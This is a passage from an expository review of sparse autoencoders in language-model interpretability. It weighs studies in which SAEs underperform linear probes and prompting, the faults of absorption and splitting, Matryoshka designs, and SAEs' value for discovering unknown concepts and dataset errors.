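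Part of the problem was the unexplained error. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions to rule out the choice of latents as a cause. On familiar kinds of examples, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, but on unfamiliar ones they scored 0.048 lower. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that helped the probes on unfamiliar examples.

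Smith and colleagues give several other possible explanations. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form, or it may represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Better training could help with distorted or missing concepts, but even a perfect SAE would not make a complicated concept simple.

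The team lowered the priority of research on improving SAEs. They write that this experiment alone would not have been enough, but they also cite the negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, known faults such as absorption, and the small number of clear successes. They argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They concluded that researchers had probably invested too much in SAEs, and turned to topics such as comparing models before and after further training.

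They did not call SAEs useless, and said they might return to them if there was significant progress on the main faults. They named the Matryoshka SAE as "one recent optimistic sign". Google DeepMind later used the design on a large scale in Gemma Scope 2. Its SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). Their release shows that the company still considered SAEs worth providing, but not that they would now match a linear probe.

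Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the probing study and the Google DeepMind post, so the two are not independent. But they had also helped develop the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and Nanda had helped develop the Matryoshka SAE, so they had little reason to want SAEs to fail. The *AxBench* team, from Stanford and a smaller research group, separately reached a similar conclusion.

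### Which SAE designs did these studies test?

The main results apply to these designs:

| Study | Task | SAE design | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probing | JumpReLU and TopK | Probes on activations |
| Wu and colleagues | Detection | JumpReLU | Difference in means |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering | JumpReLU | Prompting |
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | JumpReLU | Linear probes |
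| Jørgensen and Hansen | Steering with new labels | JumpReLU | Prompting |

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs remove shrinkage, but that was evidently not enough to make SAEs competitive at these tasks. The main results provide little evidence about whether removing absorption would be enough.

Kantamneni and colleagues did include the Matryoshka SAE in a smaller experiment. They compared eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka SAE, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents that the SAEBench team had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they averaged the probing scores over the datasets and kept the best average across levels of sparsity. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Newer designs may also have done slightly better when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

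This experiment could easily have missed a benefit from less absorption. Absorption gets worse with width in most designs, so the Matryoshka SAE has a smaller advantage at 16,000 latents than at 65,000. The main comparison also used 16 latents per probe, and a probe with several latents can compensate for absorption on its own.

The earlier worked example shows how. A parent feature occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with its child on 10%, and the parent's latent misses the tokens with the child. A probe that uses only this latent ranks three quarters of the positive examples correctly and ties with the negative ones on the rest:

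| Latents in the probe | AUC with full absorption | AUC without absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's only | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 | 1 |
| Parent's and child's | 1 | 1 |

Removing absorption should therefore help most when a researcher relies on one latent. It would help less when a probe uses 16 latents, unless so many narrow latents had absorbed the concept that the probe couldn't include them all.

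The improvements in reconstruction may not have suited probing either. Newer designs have their largest reconstruction advantage over older ones at low L0, but SAEs with a high L0 made better probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### Are the faults fundamental?

Bussmann and colleagues blame splitting, absorption and composition on the training objective, so changing the loss should be enough to reduce them. Their best evidence is the large drop in absorption on Gemma-2-2B. They also found that as Matryoshka SAEs grew wider, their performance on practical tests often improved or held steady, while that of other designs often worsened. They conclude that researchers may have overestimated how hard the remaining problems are too.

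The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well, takes longer to train, and mixes correlated features in its small prefixes. Martin-Linares and Ling, who build on the design, write that it "does not fully resolve SAE pathologies". Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all the faults, though they say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one.

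Their own attempt to remove latents that fire too often shows why. The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE depends only on how many latents fire on average, so it is the same for one latent that fires on half of all tokens as for 50 that each fire on 1%. The team added a penalty on the square of each latent's firing frequency. One latent at 50% contributes 0.25 to the sum of squares, while 50 latents at 1% together contribute 0.005. The new penalty largely eliminated the frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But a reader suggested that these latents might together represent a feature with several dimensions, which the penalty would break into pieces. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible and that they had not checked further.

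The evidence partly supports Bussmann and colleagues, because a simple change in training greatly reduced absorption, which had persisted across widths, sparsity levels and activation functions. But as long as an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, researchers have to trade absorption against hedging.

Whether the faults are fundamental is a separate question from whether SAEs are useful. An SAE could represent every feature perfectly and still have no advantage over a linear probe, which is trained with labels on the whole activation.

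### Does probing test SAEs fairly?

In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubted that probes on a few latents would generalise much better than ordinary probes, even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so a negative result counts more against a general hope about interpretability than against SAEs.

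Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this, writing that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that he would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to linear ones. He took a large gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts.

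SAEs did worse than supervised probes on SynthSAEBench even though every concept there was a single known feature, which suggests that imperfect SAEs are part of the problem. Marks's objection is stronger for concepts like harmful intent, which may combine many features in a way that no small set of latents captures.

He prefers tests in which a person reads the descriptions of latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his co-workers took a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender and removed the latents related to gender. They didn't need examples labelled by gender, as they would have with an ordinary gender probe. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well on this task too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that people would often lack labels, because those willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability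 could put it into collecting labels instead.

### Finding unknown concepts

Supervised methods can't compete with SAEs when nobody knows which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this to explain why some results on SAEs are negative and others positive. They argue that SAEs do better when the task is to discover an unknown concept than in probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher names the concept in advance.

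Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses, such as what makes people click on a news headline. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on text embeddings of the headlines.
2. Select the latents whose activations best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe what the texts that activate each latent have in common.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases, direct prompting of a language model, or the same procedure without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Rajiv Movva, a joint first author of the position paper, also led the work on this method, so the result isn't independent support for the argument.

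Other researchers have used SAEs to find differences between versions of a language model and to find protein features that predict heat resistance. Movva and co-workers used them to study what people reward when rating a model's answers, and found that raters in their data often preferred toxic answers.

Researchers at Anthropic provide the best-known example from inside a language model, although they used transcoders. They asked a model for a rhyming couplet, and it wrote a first line ending in "grab it" and a second ending in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active just after the first line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers intervened on the activations and confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

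Peng and colleagues point out that some faults matter less in this kind of work. Once a latent has suggested a hypothesis, a language model can label every headline for the concept, so the researcher can test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the latent fails to fire on a quarter of the relevant headlines, the labels can still cover them, whereas a detector that relied on the latent would miss them every time. Narrow latents can even help, since a latent for all animals would have been much weaker evidence that the model was planning to write "rabbit".

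Splitting could still make the method miss a general hypothesis. Suppose 1,000 headlines in a much larger collection express surprise, and the effect on clicks is five times its standard error. If ten narrow latents each cover 100 of these headlines, the standard error for each is about 3.2 times as large. The same effect is then about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the method might select none of the ten. A Matryoshka SAE might avoid this by keeping a general latent for surprise. Peng and colleagues don't compare designs, so their examples don't show whether the repairs make exploration more productive.

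SAEs also help people find faults in datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one that activated on question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They fixed the data before running the main comparison, so the linear probes benefited from the SAE too.

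In the probing study, a latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote far more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels did. A probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes, but the SAE was trained without the labels.

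But Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same kinds of dataset fault without an SAE. Their logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, texts by a language model often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. An SAE latent revealed this first, but they also found it by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most.

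For exploration, SAEs compete with other ways of searching data. Marks mentions a contest to uncover a model's hidden objective, in which searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. One of the Google DeepMind researchers now thinks of SAEs as something like a clustering algorithm, useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for finding a model's true concepts. He is unsure whether they suggest hypotheses better than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training beforehand.

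Researchers also disagree about how much this use is worth. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone mainly interested in known problems, such as steering, could accept their argument and still see no reason to invest more in SAEs. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in checking a model's reasoning where no data isolates the part that matters, and hidden gaps in a latent could again be a serious weakness for that task.
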